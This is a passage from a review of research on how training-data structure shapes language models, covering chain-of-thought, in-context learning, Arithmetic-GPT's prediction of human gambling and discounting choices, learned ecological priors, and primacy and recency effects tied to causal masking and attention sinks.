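Step-by-step examples can also reduce the amount of training data needed when the steps are similar. Wang, Dong and Lei (2026), in *When does Chain-of-Thought Help*, analyse an idealised learner that counts outcomes in worked examples. If all T steps follow the same rule, each example shows that rule T times, so the learner needs roughly 1/T as many examples. This advantage can vanish when every step follows a different rule. The links in Prystawski and colleagues' nets each had their own probabilities, so the reasoning gap they found did not depend on repeating one rule.

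### Local structure and burstiness

Prystawski and colleagues compare their hypothesis with an earlier one about burstiness, the tendency of an item to appear several times close together. The word "hive" may appear ten times in an article on beekeeping and not at all in the next thousand articles. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) studied how burstiness affects in-context learning, the ability to learn a new task from examples in the prompt without changing the weights.

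Researchers trained models on sequences of eight handwritten characters with labels, followed by a ninth character to label. In bursty sequences, the ninth character had already appeared three times, so a model could find its label in the sequence instead of remembering it. The more bursty the training data, the better the models became at labelling completely new characters from a few examples, and the worse they became at remembering the labels of familiar ones. To learn to label new characters from examples, the models also needed training data with a large number of rare characters. A model could do both tasks well when a few characters were very common and most were rare, as words are in natural language.

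Local structure is about which different things occur together, whereas burstiness is about when the same thing recurs. Reasoning did not help when the data had the wrong clusters, even though the variables still came in small groups, so it matters which variables occur together. Burstiness explains how models can use examples in the prompt, while local structure explains how they can combine facts that never appeared in the same training sample.

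Chan and colleagues also found that recurrent networks, an older design, did not develop in-context learning on the same data, even with the same number of weights. The claim that data structure is enough should therefore be limited to a particular kind of network.

### What sets off reasoning in a base model

Local structure may explain why steps improve an answer, but it doesn't explain why a large model begins to write them. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Wang, Dravid and colleagues, 2026) found that the first words of a response can greatly affect accuracy. The base model Olmo-3-7B solved 42% of the problems in MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark. When the researchers made every response begin with a full stop, a blank line and the word "Okay", it solved 78%. Further training with reinforcement learning made the same opening much more likely, and the resulting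 model solved 75%.

In the data for mid-training, a late stage of pretraining on selected text, 83% of the synthetic reasoning traces began with "Okay". To test whether this mattered, Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout that data and repeated a shortened version of the stage. Responses that began with "Chicken" were then correct 37% of the time, up from 2% with the unedited data. When they similarly replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose", the instruction "Think duck duck goose" worked about as well as "Think step by step".

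These results complement the local-structure account, since they concern what triggers reasoning and that account concerns why reasoning is useful. But they count against local structure as a full explanation of how chatbots come to reason, because Olmo's data contained many worked solutions to imitate, while the samples from Bayes nets contained none. Not all models respond to such cues, either. The researchers found no effective opening for Llama-3.1-8B among those they tried.

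### Steps that follow from the one before

The form of the steps also matters, and models sometimes learn better from longer solutions. In *On the Bias of Next-Token Predictors Toward Systematically Inefficient Reasoning*, Alberghi, Demyanenko and colleagues (2025) trained small models to find the route with the lowest total weight through a network of points arranged in layers. Some models learned from efficient solutions, which work out the best route to every point in one layer before moving to the next, while others learned from solutions that follow one route as far as it goes, then backtrack and correct earlier totals. The backtracking solutions took about 75% more steps. Models trained on them therefore saw about a third fewer problems for the same number of training tokens, but still solved more new problems than the models trained on efficient solutions.

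Length alone does not explain why the backtracking solutions worked better. Writing every efficient step twice slightly lowered accuracy, and solutions that explored the network in random order were longer than the efficient ones but gave the worst results of the three orders. Models trained on the backtracking solutions were more confident about each next token. Alberghi and colleagues suggest that these solutions are easier to learn because each step usually builds on the one just written. The evidence is correlational, and the models could also have become confident because they learned the task well.

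In this task, the question contained the whole network, so training had not kept any relevant facts apart. Models trained without reasoning steps still failed to generalise to large networks. Reasoning therefore helps both when training data lacks some combinations of facts and when a calculation is too long for a model to learn to do in one step.

In *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning*, Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026) develop a related idea of locality, based on how far back in a text a model must look to predict the next token. They fine-tuned a small Qwen model to solve equations. When the training solutions gave the new equation after every operation, the model answered 97.3% of problems correctly. When the solutions listed only the operations, such as "subtract 13 from both sides", it answered 58.7% correctly, hardly better than the 56.4%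 for a model trained to answer without steps. Writing steps therefore helped little unless the latest ones contained what the model needed to continue.

Nadgir and colleagues' explanation is that a model can reuse short transitions in new combinations. If a problem has ten stages with three possible states at each, and any state can lead to any state in the next stage, there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible solutions but only 81 different transitions. They prove that the expected number of random solutions needed to cover all but a fraction ε of the possible ones is at most the number of transitions divided by ε. In this example, covering 95% would take at most 1,620 solutions on average. Chaining gives a learner with fragmented facts the same advantage, but here the fragments are pieces of reasoning.

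Relying on recent steps also makes errors spread. When Nadgir and colleagues inserted random operations into the solutions, the model that restated the equation every time often carried its own mistakes forward and got fewer answers right than the model that listed only operations. The operations-only model was more robust because its answers depended less on its steps. Even without inserted operations, 16.6% of its correct answers came after incorrect reasoning.

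Larger models also seem to reason fairly locally. Nadgir and colleagues tested Qwen3-14B on school mathematics problems whose correct solutions averaged about a thousand tokens. When they restricted the model to the question and the last 70 tokens of its own reasoning, it kept 75% of its normal accuracy. It solved none of the problems with only 70 randomly chosen earlier tokens.

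## How training on arithmetic alone predicts human choices

Prystawski and colleagues varied which facts occurred together in their invented worlds, while Zhu and colleagues studied a simpler property of training data, how often particular numbers occur. They trained a small language model called Arithmetic-GPT on a million equations, which taught it only the calculation a rational person would use to choose. The training data contained no words and no records of anyone's choices, so the model had no human reasoning to copy. They then used its internal representations to predict which gambles people accept and when people prefer less money sooner to more money later.

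### Expected value, prospect theory and discounting

The expected value of a gamble is the sum of its payoffs, each multiplied by its probability:

EV = Σ pᵢ · xᵢ.

*Decision by Sampling* (Stewart, 2009) describes an experiment by Kahneman and Tversky in which 80% of subjects chose a certain £3,000 over an 80% chance of £4,000, even though the gamble has a higher expected value of £3,200. When the experimenters divided both probabilities by four, 65% preferred a 20% chance of £4,000 to a 25% chance of £3,000. A cautious person might reasonably make the first choice, but no fixed values for the two sums can explain both majorities, because dividing the probabilities by the same number doesn't change their ratio.

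Prospect theory explains the reversal by replacing amounts and probabilities with subjective versions of them. Its value function is

U(x) = x^α for gains, and −λ · |x|^β for losses,

and its probability weighting function is

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ).

A gamble is then worth Σ w(pᵢ) · U(xᵢ). If α and β are below 1, each extra pound matters less than the one before, so people are cautious about gains but will gamble to avoid a loss. λ is the measure of loss aversion used earlier. If γ is below 1, people give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones. Tversky and Kahneman estimated γ at 0.61 for gains. At that value, an 80% chance counts as only 61%, which makes the certain £3,000 attractive. Chances of 20% and 25% count as 26% and 29%, which are so close that people choose the larger prize.

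For payments at different times, a consistent chooser multiplies each payment by a discount factor d for every unit of delay, which gives a present value of

PV = Σ d^t · x_t.

People's choices are often closer to hyperbolic discounting, in which a payment x after a delay t is worth x/(1 + kt). Suppose k is 0.1 per day. Someone offered $100 today or $108 tomorrow takes the $100, because the later payment is worth $98.18. If both payments are delayed by another 30 days, they are worth $25.00 and $26.34, and the same person prefers to wait for the $108. A constant discount factor can't produce this reversal, because the extra 30 days would shrink both values in the same proportion.

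### A million equations

Arithmetic-GPT has about 10 million weights and the same basic design as larger GPT models. Its vocabulary consists of numbers, arithmetic symbols and a few special markers. Zhu and colleagues trained it from random weights by next-token prediction on equations such as "30*0.79-261*0.83=-192.93". Each equation combines two outcomes, as an expected value or present value calculation does. In a tenth of cases, they replaced the probability with an "unknown" marker so that the model could later process gambles with unstated odds.

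They made four versions of the data. In the uniform version, every probability from 0 to 1 was equally likely, and so was every amount from 0 to 300. The ecological version imitated the frequencies of numbers in people's surroundings, which psychologists call an ecological distribution. Its probabilities came from a Beta(0.27, 0.27) distribution, whose density is proportional to

[p(1 − p)]^(−0.73).

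This curve is U-shaped, so values near 0 and 1 are common and values near 0.5 are rare. The amounts followed a power law with an exponent of −0.945, which makes amounts around 100 about a ninth as common as amounts around 10.

The other two versions were ablations that kept the uniform or ecological numbers on the left of each equation but corrupted the answers. Zhu and colleagues write in the main text that each answer had a 50% chance of having the wrong sign, but in a note to the results they write that the answers were removed and the signs randomised. Either way, the model could not reliably learn whether a calculation ended in a gain or a loss.

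The equations contain no language, but language influenced the choice of numbers. The Beta distribution fits how often English speakers use phrases such as "impossible" and "always", and the power law fits debits from British bank accounts. People may say "never" and "always" more often than is accurate. If so, the ecological data could reflect some of this exaggeration even though it contains no human choices.

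### Predicting people's choices

Arithmetic-GPT can complete equations but cannot choose between gambles. To compare it with people, Zhu and colleagues wrote each option as a calculation, gave it to the trained model and recorded the final layer's activations just before the answer. They did the same for the difference between the two options. They then used these activations to predict how often people chose each option, by fitting a logistic regression, a formula that converts a weighted sum of inputs into a probability. Human data therefore determined the regression weights but not the activations.

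The human data came from four earlier collections. Two of them, choices13k (about 13,000 problems) and cpc18 (270 problems), contain choices between gambles. The other two, gershman20 and agrawal23, contain choices between payments at different times. The table gives the percentage of variation in people's choices that each method explained.

| Method | choices13k | cpc18 | gershman20 | agrawal23 |
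|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic-GPT, ecological | 70.8 | 65.5 | 67.8 | 95.5 |
| Arithmetic-GPT, uniform | 69.3 | 63.2 | 64.0 | 96.1 |
| Arithmetic-GPT, ecological, ablated | 61.4 | 33.8 | 60.7 | 80.1 |
| Arithmetic-GPT, uniform, ablated | 57.5 | 37.9 | 59.8 | 81.1 |
| Arithmetic-GPT, untrained | 21.0 | 28.4 | 10.8 | 21.1 |
| LLaMA-3, activations from problems in words | 66.2 | 55.7 | 66.5 | 98.0 |
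| LLaMA-3, activations from equations | 63.6 | 34.8 | 69.3 | 96.0 |
| LLaMA-3, its own choices | 14.2 | 8.3 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Prospect theory | 51.5 | 54.2 | – | – |
| Hyperbolic discounting | – | – | 53.4 | 36.1 |
| Expected value | 31.6 | 43.9 | 41.7 | 26.1 |
| Neural network trained on human choices | 82.7 | 97.8 | 60.6 | 94.0 |

The ecological model did better than prospect theory and Meta's 70-billion-weight LLaMA-3 on both sets of gambles, but LLaMA-3 did slightly better on delayed payments. These comparisons give the language models an advantage over the psychological theories, because a more flexible formula can fit chance patterns in the data. Prospect theory has only a few adjustable numbers, while the regression on Arithmetic-GPT's three sets of 320 activations could have up to 960 inputs.

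Zhu and colleagues checked for overfitting by fitting the regression to 90% of each dataset and predicting the rest. On the held-out data, the ecological model explained 57.7% of the variation in choices13k and 51.7% in cpc18, compared with 51.5% and 54.2% for prospect theory. Prospect theory had an advantage in this comparison because they fitted and scored it on the same data. The network trained directly on human choices overfitted badly on cpc18, where its score fell from 97.8% to 50.3% on held-out data.

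The choice of discount factor also complicates the scores for delayed payments. Zhu and colleagues set it at 0.85 a year and 0.99 a day and treated the two as equivalent. But a daily factor of 0.99 compounds to less than 0.03 over a year, so the same delay would reduce a payment's value far more when expressed in days.

### Frequencies and correct answers

Training on arithmetic with ecological rather than uniformly distributed numbers improved the fit to human choices only slightly. The gain was 1.5 percentage points on choices13k, and the uniform model scored higher on agrawal23. On held-out choices, the ecological model scored higher on all four datasets, but by only 1.3 points on choices13k and 0.4 on gershman20. The largest gain, 5.4 points on cpc18, is uncertain because that dataset is small.

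Corrupting the answers in the training data reduced the fit to human choices far more. On held-out problems from choices13k, both ablated models explained 38.5%, compared with 33.1% for an untrained network. The untrained network reaches 33.1% because its activations still depend on the numbers in the problem, and the regression can use that information. The ablated ecological model was trained on the same probabilities and amounts as the intact one, so most of the benefit came from learning to calculate, and realistic numbers contributed little without correct answers.

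Zhu and colleagues also varied the distributions of probabilities and amounts separately, training a model on each of the nine combinations of three probability distributions and three amount distributions. Scores on held-out gambles ranged only from 55.5% to 57.7%. The fully ecological combination did best, but the model trained on uniform distributions of both probabilities and amounts scored 56.4%. For delayed payments, the best results came from amounts even more skewed towards small values than the bank debits. These results do not suggest that a model's representations are useful because its training data match the real world exactly.

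Ecological numbers may also have helped by improving the model's arithmetic. On uniformly distributed test problems, the model trained on ecological numbers gave the correct answer a probability of 0.94, compared with 0.83 for the model trained on uniform numbers. Zhu and colleagues suggest that ecological data is burstier, in Chan and colleagues' sense, because similar numbers keep recurring. Since learning to calculate matters so much for predicting people's choices, part of the ecological model's small advantage could come from better calculation instead of more human-like treatment of numbers.

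Training on 10,000 equations instead of a million did not lower the model's score on held-out gambles, but shrinking the network to about 30,000 weights reduced the score from 57.7% to 30.6%. Zhu and colleagues attribute the drop to the network's smaller capacity. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the smaller network also gives the regression at most 48 inputs instead of 960.

### The curves inside the model

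Ecological data more clearly affected how the model represented individual numbers. Zhu and colleagues gave the model probabilities from 0 to 1, amounts from −300 to 300 and a range of discount factors. They then reduced the activations for each kind of number to one dimension, preserving the distances between activations as closely as possible. If the model represented probabilities evenly, plotting this dimension against the probabilities would give a straight line.

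The ecological model's curves resembled those of prospect theory and hyperbolic discounting. The curve for probabilities was flatter near 0.5 and steeper near 0 and 1. The curve for amounts flattened as gains or losses grew, and was steeper for losses. The curves from LLaMA-3 and the uniform and ablated models looked less human. These curves are the best evidence that the frequency of numbers matters.

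The match with people is approximate. The best-fitting γ was 0.58, close to Tversky and Kahneman's 0.61, and the discounting parameter k was 0.08, within the usual human range of 0.01 to 0.1. But α and β were 0.42 and 0.45, below the usual 0.5 to 0.9. The loss aversion coefficient was 1.4, well below the classic human estimate of 2.25, although some more recent estimates are also below 2.25. The curves also had jumps that the smooth formulas leave out.

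### Why common numbers could distort judgement

Zhu and colleagues took their distribution of amounts from work on decision by sampling, a theory by Stewart, Chater and Brown (2006) that explains the same curves in people. According to this theory, people judge an amount by comparing it with a few others that come to mind, without any internal scale that converts money into value. The amount's subjective value is the proportion of those other amounts that it exceeds. In Stewart's example, someone compares a gain of £12 with £1, £5, £33, £45 and £82. It is larger than two of the five, so its value is 2/5.

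The amounts that come to mind depend on the amounts people have encountered, which Stewart and colleagues approximated with payments into and out of accounts at a large British bank. Small payments are much more common than large ones, so adding £10 to £20 passes many remembered amounts, while adding it to £1,000 passes very few. The curve of subjective value therefore flattens as amounts grow, as in prospect theory. A power function with an exponent of about 0.47 describes the curve, close to the 0.43 to 0.54 that earlier experiments had found in people. This agreement depends on the range of payments, since the exponent drops to 0.11 when Stewart and colleagues include the largest ones.

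The same reasoning applies to probabilities. Suppose people judge a probability by its rank among the probabilities they usually meet, which follow a Beta(0.27, 0.27) distribution. About 30% of those probabilities are below 0.1, so 0.1 has a rank of 0.30 and feels larger than it is. By symmetry, 0.9 has a rank of 0.70 and feels smaller than it is. Moving from 0 to 0.1 raises the rank by 0.30, while moving from 0.4 to 0.5 raises it by only 0.04. If all probabilities were equally common, each one's rank would equal its value and there would be no distortion.

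Ranking alone predicts more distortion than prospect theory, which gives a probability of 0.1 a weight of only 0.19 when γ is 0.61. Ranking also may not explain Arithmetic-GPT's curves, because the model's training never required it to rank numbers. The model had much more practice distinguishing 0.01 from 0.02 than 0.51 from 0.52, so it may instead represent common numbers more precisely. The curve for losses needs another explanation, because Stewart derives loss aversion from small debits being more common than small credits, and Zhu and colleagues drew all their amounts from one distribution.

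Decision by sampling has done badly as a theory of people in a strict test. In *A Preregistered Falsification Test of the Decision by Sampling Model*, Forsgren, Frimanson and Juslin (2025) gave people 60 choices with mostly low or mostly high amounts, then gave everyone the same six choices. The theory predicts that the larger prizes in the final choices would seem more valuable after low amounts, so people would take more risks to win them. The 728 participants analysed chose the riskier option 45% of the time after low amounts and 44% after high ones. The data favoured no effect by about 12 to 1. Earlier experiments that seemed to support the theory had often changed the range of amounts as well as their ranks.

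Forsgren and colleagues did find that context mattered when they presented some of the choices as jobs on a crowd-working website, where a worker might not be paid. People with little experience of the site chose the riskier option about 60% of the time when it was presented as a job and under 30% of the time when it was presented as a gamble. Forsgren and colleagues suggest that people may draw comparisons only from long-term memory, which 60 recent choices would hardly change. This version of the theory is closer to Arithmetic-GPT, whose weights reflect all of its training.

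### Representations and choices

A model's activations can contain much of the information needed to predict human choices even when the model's own choices are not human-like. When Zhu and colleagues described the gambles in words and asked LLaMA-3 to choose, its preferences explained only 14.2% of the variation in choices13k. A regression on the same model's activations explained 66.2%.

The contrast is even sharper for Arithmetic-GPT. On ecological problems, the intact ecological model gave the correct expected value a probability of 0.98. Someone who used its answers to choose between gambles would almost always pick the one with the higher expected value, and that strategy predicts people poorly. The bias appears only in the regression and in the compressed curves. It would be more accurate to say that training on arithmetic produces representations researchers can use to predict human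 choices than that it produces a biased chooser.

Larger models often choose by expected value too. *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour* (2025) compares GPT-4o with people on gambles from a 1992 paper by Tversky and Kahneman. The typical person valued a 5% chance of $100 at $14 and a 95% chance at $78. GPT-4o valued them at $5 and $95, exactly their expected values. In Marks and Vollberg's experiments, GPT-5.2 took a gamble 99% of the time when its expected value was higher than the certain alternative and 3% of the time when it was lower. The older and smaller GPT-4o mini was much less consistent, at 83% and 54%. The models' answers mostly show no sign of human-like representations of numbers, even if the models contain them.

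### Learning to ignore base rates

Earlier work trained networks to make probability judgements and found biases in the answers themselves. In *A theory of learning to infer* (2020), Dasgupta, Schulz and colleagues proposed that people learn from experience how to combine evidence with base rates, instead of applying Bayes' rule each time. A mind or network with limited capacity has to concentrate on the kinds of problem it meets most often, so it makes systematic errors on the others.

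Suppose a test is positive for 90% of people with a disease and 10% of people without it. For diseases that affect 40% to 60% of those tested, a positive result means an 86% to 93% chance of disease. Someone who has only encountered such diseases could ignore the base rate, always answer 90%, and be wrong by no more than about four percentage points. For a disease that affects only 1% of those tested, the correct answer is about 8%, so the same rule is wrong by about 82 points.

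Dasgupta and colleagues trained networks on a range of inference problems and limited the number of hidden units, the components between input and output. According to the review *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023), a network with a single hidden unit showed several human biases without being given examples of biased human judgments. These included base-rate neglect and conservatism, or changing one's mind too little in response to evidence. The review connects this to resource-rational analysis, since restricting a network's size is a practical way to limit its computation.

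Dasgupta and colleagues also varied the problems people practised, in an experiment described in *The molecular memory code and synaptic plasticity* (2022). Some participants repeatedly saw problems with informative evidence and uninformative base rates. They learned to ignore the base rates and made errors when base rates later mattered. Others saw the reverse and learned to neglect the evidence. The two groups answered identical test problems differently, so the bias depended on the distribution of problems they had practised.

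Prystawski and colleagues' models made the opposite error when they relied on overall frequencies, especially after training on nearly unrelated variables. Both errors may come from ignoring whatever was uninformative in training. People also neglect base rates to varying degrees. *The Surprising Benefits of Base Rate Neglect in Robust Aggregation* (2024) reports that about 5% of predictions in its experiment ignored the base rate completely, while 12% agreed with Bayes' rule. On a scale from 0 for complete neglect to 1 for full use, the average participant scored 0.45.

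Limited capacity could also explain why familiar content helps people reason. *The molecular memory code and synaptic plasticity* cites a study by Cohen and colleagues (2017) in which people departed further from Bayes' rule when the numbers in a medical problem were implausible, such as a test with an 80% false positive rate. The paper compares this effect to belief bias in syllogisms. A reasoner that has practised mostly on realistic problems should make most of its errors on unrealistic ones, even if nobody has taught it a fallacy.

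### Ecological priors

Zhu and colleagues could test realistic frequencies because earlier researchers had measured them. For most problems, nobody knows how often each version occurs in everyday life. Researchers have therefore often had to guess the ecological prior, meaning expectations before seeing any evidence that match the learner's surroundings. *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* mentions a model of how people learn relationships between quantities. The model assumed that 98.8% of these relationships were linear, a figure chosen mainly because it worked.

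For *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning*, Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 2 to name pairs of related quantities, such as calorie intake and weight, and to produce 20 pairs of values for each. About 75% of the resulting 10,000 relationships were linear, and most of these were increasing. They trained a network on these problems to predict the next value from the examples so far. During testing, the network had to learn each new relationship in context.

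Like people, the network learned increasing lines more easily than decreasing ones, with an average squared error of 0.53 compared with 0.93. Also like people, it had difficulty learning relationships that both rise and fall, and its predictions were too low when it extended a line beyond the values it had seen. On a task where people drew curves through scattered points, its predictions were closer to their drawings than those of a similar network trained with a hand-designed prior.

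Jagadish and colleagues extended the method to sorting objects into categories and choosing between options. For the choices, they generated three sets of problems. In one, some attributes mattered much more than others, and the trained network relied largely on a single attribute. In another, all the attributes pointed in the same direction, and the network weighted them almost equally. When the problems had neither property, it used a more balanced combination of attributes. People use the same strategies when they have the corresponding information. But networks trained on hand-designed problems also developed these strategies, so the result doesn't depend on using a language model.

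The method doesn't separate the statistics of the world from those of human writing as cleanly as Arithmetic-GPT does. Claude 2 learned about calories and weight from text, and simple, increasing relationships may be more common in text than in the world. Jagadish and colleagues asked Claude 2 for true values instead of human guesses, and they compared the generated relationships with 60 real datasets. This makes gross distortions less likely, but those datasets also contain only relationships that somebody thought worth recording.

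## How recall demands in training produce primacy and recency

In 1989, Anderson and Milson proposed that forgetting is an adaptation to how often people need information again. Recent information is more likely to come up again than older information, and patterns of recurrence in news articles, emails and social media posts resemble the human forgetting curve. Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025) built on this idea in *Lost in the Middle* to explain how language models use long inputs. They trained models from scratch on memory tasks that differed in which parts of a list the models had to recall. The models developed human-like recall patterns without seeing examples of human recall.

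### The serial position curve

When people try to recall a list of words they have studied, they usually remember the first few and the last few best. Psychologists call these advantages primacy and recency. A graph of recall against list position, called the serial position curve, is therefore U-shaped.

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in an earlier paper also titled *Lost in the Middle*, found a similar curve in language models. They gave each model a question with 10, 20 or 30 Wikipedia passages, only one of which contained the answer, and varied the position of that passage. Accuracy was usually highest when that passage came first or last. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, accuracy could drop by more than 20% when the passage was in the middle. In the worst cases, the model scored below the 56.1% it reached with no passages.

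Primacy and recency are memory biases, but they affect reasoning over long inputs. A model that overlooks a premise in the middle of a report can reach a false conclusion even if every step it takes is valid. The risk should be greater when a question requires several facts from different places, a case that *Lost in the Middle, and In-Between* (2024) examines. The comparison with human memory is loose, because a person tested on a list can no longer see it, whereas the model's whole input is still available when it answers.

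Some studies find patterns other than the U shape. *HELMET* (2024) found that, with inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, models generally did best with the most recent text, and often did better with information in the middle than at the start. *Words Speak Louder Than Order* (2026) reports that Gemma 4 favours earlier positions, by an amount that varied more than fivefold between test conditions.

Janik (2023), in *Aspects of human memory and Large Language Models*, gave models lists of facts such as "Paul has a guitar" and found a U-shaped recall curve in the base model GPT-J. All the Pythia models tested showed primacy, but only some showed recency. An earlier release of the same models, trained with different settings, showed recency much more consistently. Janik argues that models learn these patterns from text, because people structure their narratives to suit their memories. Salvatore and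 colleagues tested whether the patterns could arise without narratives.

### Free recall and running span

Salvatore and colleagues trained GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Large and a one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model from random weights. They used 100,000 lists of 64 randomly chosen nouns and went through the full set 25 times.

In the free recall task, the model had to reproduce the whole list in any order, so every position mattered equally. In the running span task, a marker at the end of the list indicated that the model had to recall the last n words, where n was a random number from 1 to 7. If all seven values of n are equally likely, the model needs the last word in every trial, the fourth from last in four trials out of seven, the seventh from last in one out of seven, and earlier words in none. In the combined task, the model first recalled the last n words and then the whole list.

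The researchers borrowed three measures from studies of human memory. To illustrate them, suppose a model studies four lists of five words and recalls the words in these positions, in this order: 1, 2, 5 from the first list; 1, 2, 3, 5 from the second; 5, 4, 1 from the third; and 1, 4, 5 from the fourth.

| Position in the list | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists from which the model recalled the word | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
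| Serial position curve | 100% | 50% | 25% | 50% | 100% |
| Probability of first recall | 75% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 25% |

The probability of first recall shows where the model begins. The third measure, conditional response probability, shows how it moves through the list. It is the number of times the model took a step of a given size, divided by the number of times it could have done so. In the example, the model had seven chances to go to the next word in the list and took four of them, so the probability of a +1 step is 4/7, or 0.57.

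After training on free recall alone, all three models recalled almost every word, so their serial position curves were nearly flat. Primacy appeared in the order of recall, as the models tended to start with the first word and move forward one word at a time. After training on running span, the models recalled words near the end of the list more often than earlier ones. Some of this recency effect comes from the task itself, which requires recalling those words more often.

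Training on both tasks gave the two GPT-2 models a U-shaped serial position curve when they recalled the whole list. The Llama model still recalled almost everything, but it now began from either the start or the end of the list.

For GPT-2, this pair of demands is minimal in the sense defined earlier, because the two together produced the U shape and neither did alone. Salvatore and colleagues acknowledge that other combinations of tasks might also produce it. To get closer to ordinary next-token prediction, they tried a task in which the model saw a list of 64 random symbols, then a short run of symbols from the list, and had to supply the ones that came next. All the models did almost perfectly whether the runs came from anywhere in the list or mostly from near the end. When each trial included one run of each kind, the U shape returned, although it was much shallower in the Llama model.

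Salvatore and colleagues interpret the Llama results as evidence that larger models have less position bias. However, Llama also differs from GPT-2 in design, and other evidence on size conflicts with this interpretation. Liu and colleagues found that the smallest Llama 2 model, with 7 billion weights, favoured only the end of its input, while the versions with 13 and 70 billion favoured both the beginning and the end.

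### What the demands leave unexplained

The recall demands explain recency more easily than primacy. In the combined task, the model needs the last seven words more often than the rest. But it needs words 1 to 57 equally often, so these frequencies don't explain why it would recall the first word better than the thirtieth.

The training answers don't explain the order of recall either. The researchers shuffled the words in the free recall answers, so a model that matched its data perfectly would start with each of the 64 words equally often. Salvatore and colleagues cite a 2021 theoretical analysis by Zhang, Griffiths and Norman, in which starting from the beginning is the best strategy for recalling a whole list. That may explain why people start there, but next-token training on shuffled answers doesn't reward a model for choosing a good order.

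Salvatore and colleagues therefore looked for a cause in the networks themselves by training two other designs, a recurrent network and T5, on free recall. The recurrent network, which reads a list one word at a time, recalled the early words almost perfectly, usually began with the first word and tended to move forward through the list. T5 has a separate encoder that reads the input in both directions, so its representation of each word can depend on later words as well as earlier ones. Its recall curve was flat, and it began anywhere in the list with about equal probability, as expected from the shuffled answers.

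So uniform demand was not enough to produce primacy in every network. Salvatore and colleagues conclude that the network must also process the list in one direction. This is plausible, but T5 and the recurrent network differ in many other ways. Reading in both directions also doesn't always prevent position bias. Liu and colleagues found that the accuracy of Flan-UL2, another model with an encoder, varied by only 1.9 percentage points with the position of the answer when inputs were no longer than those in its training. On longer inputs, it did worse when the answer was in the middle. The effect is not specific to transformers, since *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba* (2025) reports both primacy and recency in a model of a different design.

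### Causal masking and attention sinks

GPT-2 and Llama process text in one direction because of causal masking. In a transformer, attention gives each position a weighted average of information from other positions. The causal mask sets the weights on later positions to zero. Without the mask, a model in training could use the token it was supposed to predict.

The causal mask gives early tokens an advantage that grows with the number of layers. For example, suppose each of four tokens attends equally to itself and all earlier tokens. After one layer, all four contribute 25% to the representation of the last token. After two layers, their contributions are 52%, 27%, 15% and 6%, because the first layer has already mixed the first token into the other three. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that with attention alone, and under certain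 limits on the weights, the first token's share approaches 100% as layers are added.

Trained models also develop attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a lot of attention even when they carry little meaning. The sink is usually the first token. Each layer of a model contains attention heads, units that compute separate sets of attention weights. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) counted a head as having a sink if the first token received more than 30% of the head's attention on average. In the base version of Llama 3 8B, 99% of heads met this standard on natural text and 91% on random tokens.

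Gu and colleagues trace attention sinks partly to softmax, the formula that makes a head's attention weights add up to one. Even when no earlier token is useful to the head, the weights must have the same total, and the first token can absorb the attention while adding little to the result. When they used a formula without this constraint, sinks did not form in models with up to a billion parameters, and the models predicted text about as well.

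To test whether attention sinks support primacy, Salvatore and colleagues disrupted every attention layer that had a strong sink on the first token. In free recall, accuracy fell across the whole list, but most for the first word. In the combined task, the GPT-2 models lost their U-shaped curve, while Llama became worse only near the beginning. Running span performance did not change significantly. In GPT-2 Small, disrupting attention to other positions affected only nearby words, so the loss across the whole list was specific to the first token.

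These results show that the trained models relied on their sinks to recall whole lists. Free recall requires 64 words instead of at most seven, so it is the harder task and may be more sensitive to damage of any kind. A network that depends on a sink after training might have been able to learn the task without one. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes training the same small network on the same data with two versions of the loss. When the loss covered every position, the first token received 31.6% of attention. When it covered only the final answer, the first token received 4.9%, yet recall was about the same, at 32.0% and 33.3% respectively.

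### Position bias in untrained networks

Some researchers argue that the U shape comes from the architecture and exists before training. Causal masking favours the beginning, and residual connections can favour the end. A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, so part of each token's representation passes through unchanged. In the example with four tokens, if half of each new representation comes from the old one, the tokens contribute 26%, 19%, 16% and 39% to the last token's representation after two layers, which is a lopsided U in an untrained network.

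Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, derives this U shape mathematically for deep networks and reports finding it in untrained versions of GPT-2 and Qwen2. The test measured how strongly a small change to each input token affected the network's final representation. In Qwen2, the shape was almost the same with and without position encoding, which gives a transformer information about where each token is. The U remained after pretraining, and the ratio between its highest and lowest points grew from about 100 to about 1,000.

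Chowdhury concludes that ordinary training does not overcome the architecture's bias. But a tenfold increase suggests that something in training strengthened the bias, and text that mostly requires information from the two ends of the input could have that effect. Chowdhury acknowledges that the measure is indirect. A token can influence the output without helping the model recall it, and an untrained network can't answer questions about any part of its input.

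*A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) compares a similar theory with ten pretrained models. It calculates each position's influence from masking, residual connections and position encodings. The average discrepancy from the measured influence was 0.09, where 0 is a perfect match, compared with 0.62 for a calculation that left out residual connections. However, the strength of the residual connections was taken from the trained models, so the good fit doesn't separate the effects of architecture from those of training. The paper also leaves the link between influence and failures of recall to future work.

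*An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers* (Huan and Yuan, 2026) finds that causal masking and residual connections do not by themselves guarantee a U shape, because the result also depends on the weights, the data and the required output. Salvatore and colleagues' free recall results are consistent with this. GPT-2 has residual connections, yet it began its recall at the start of the list and showed no sign of favouring the end.

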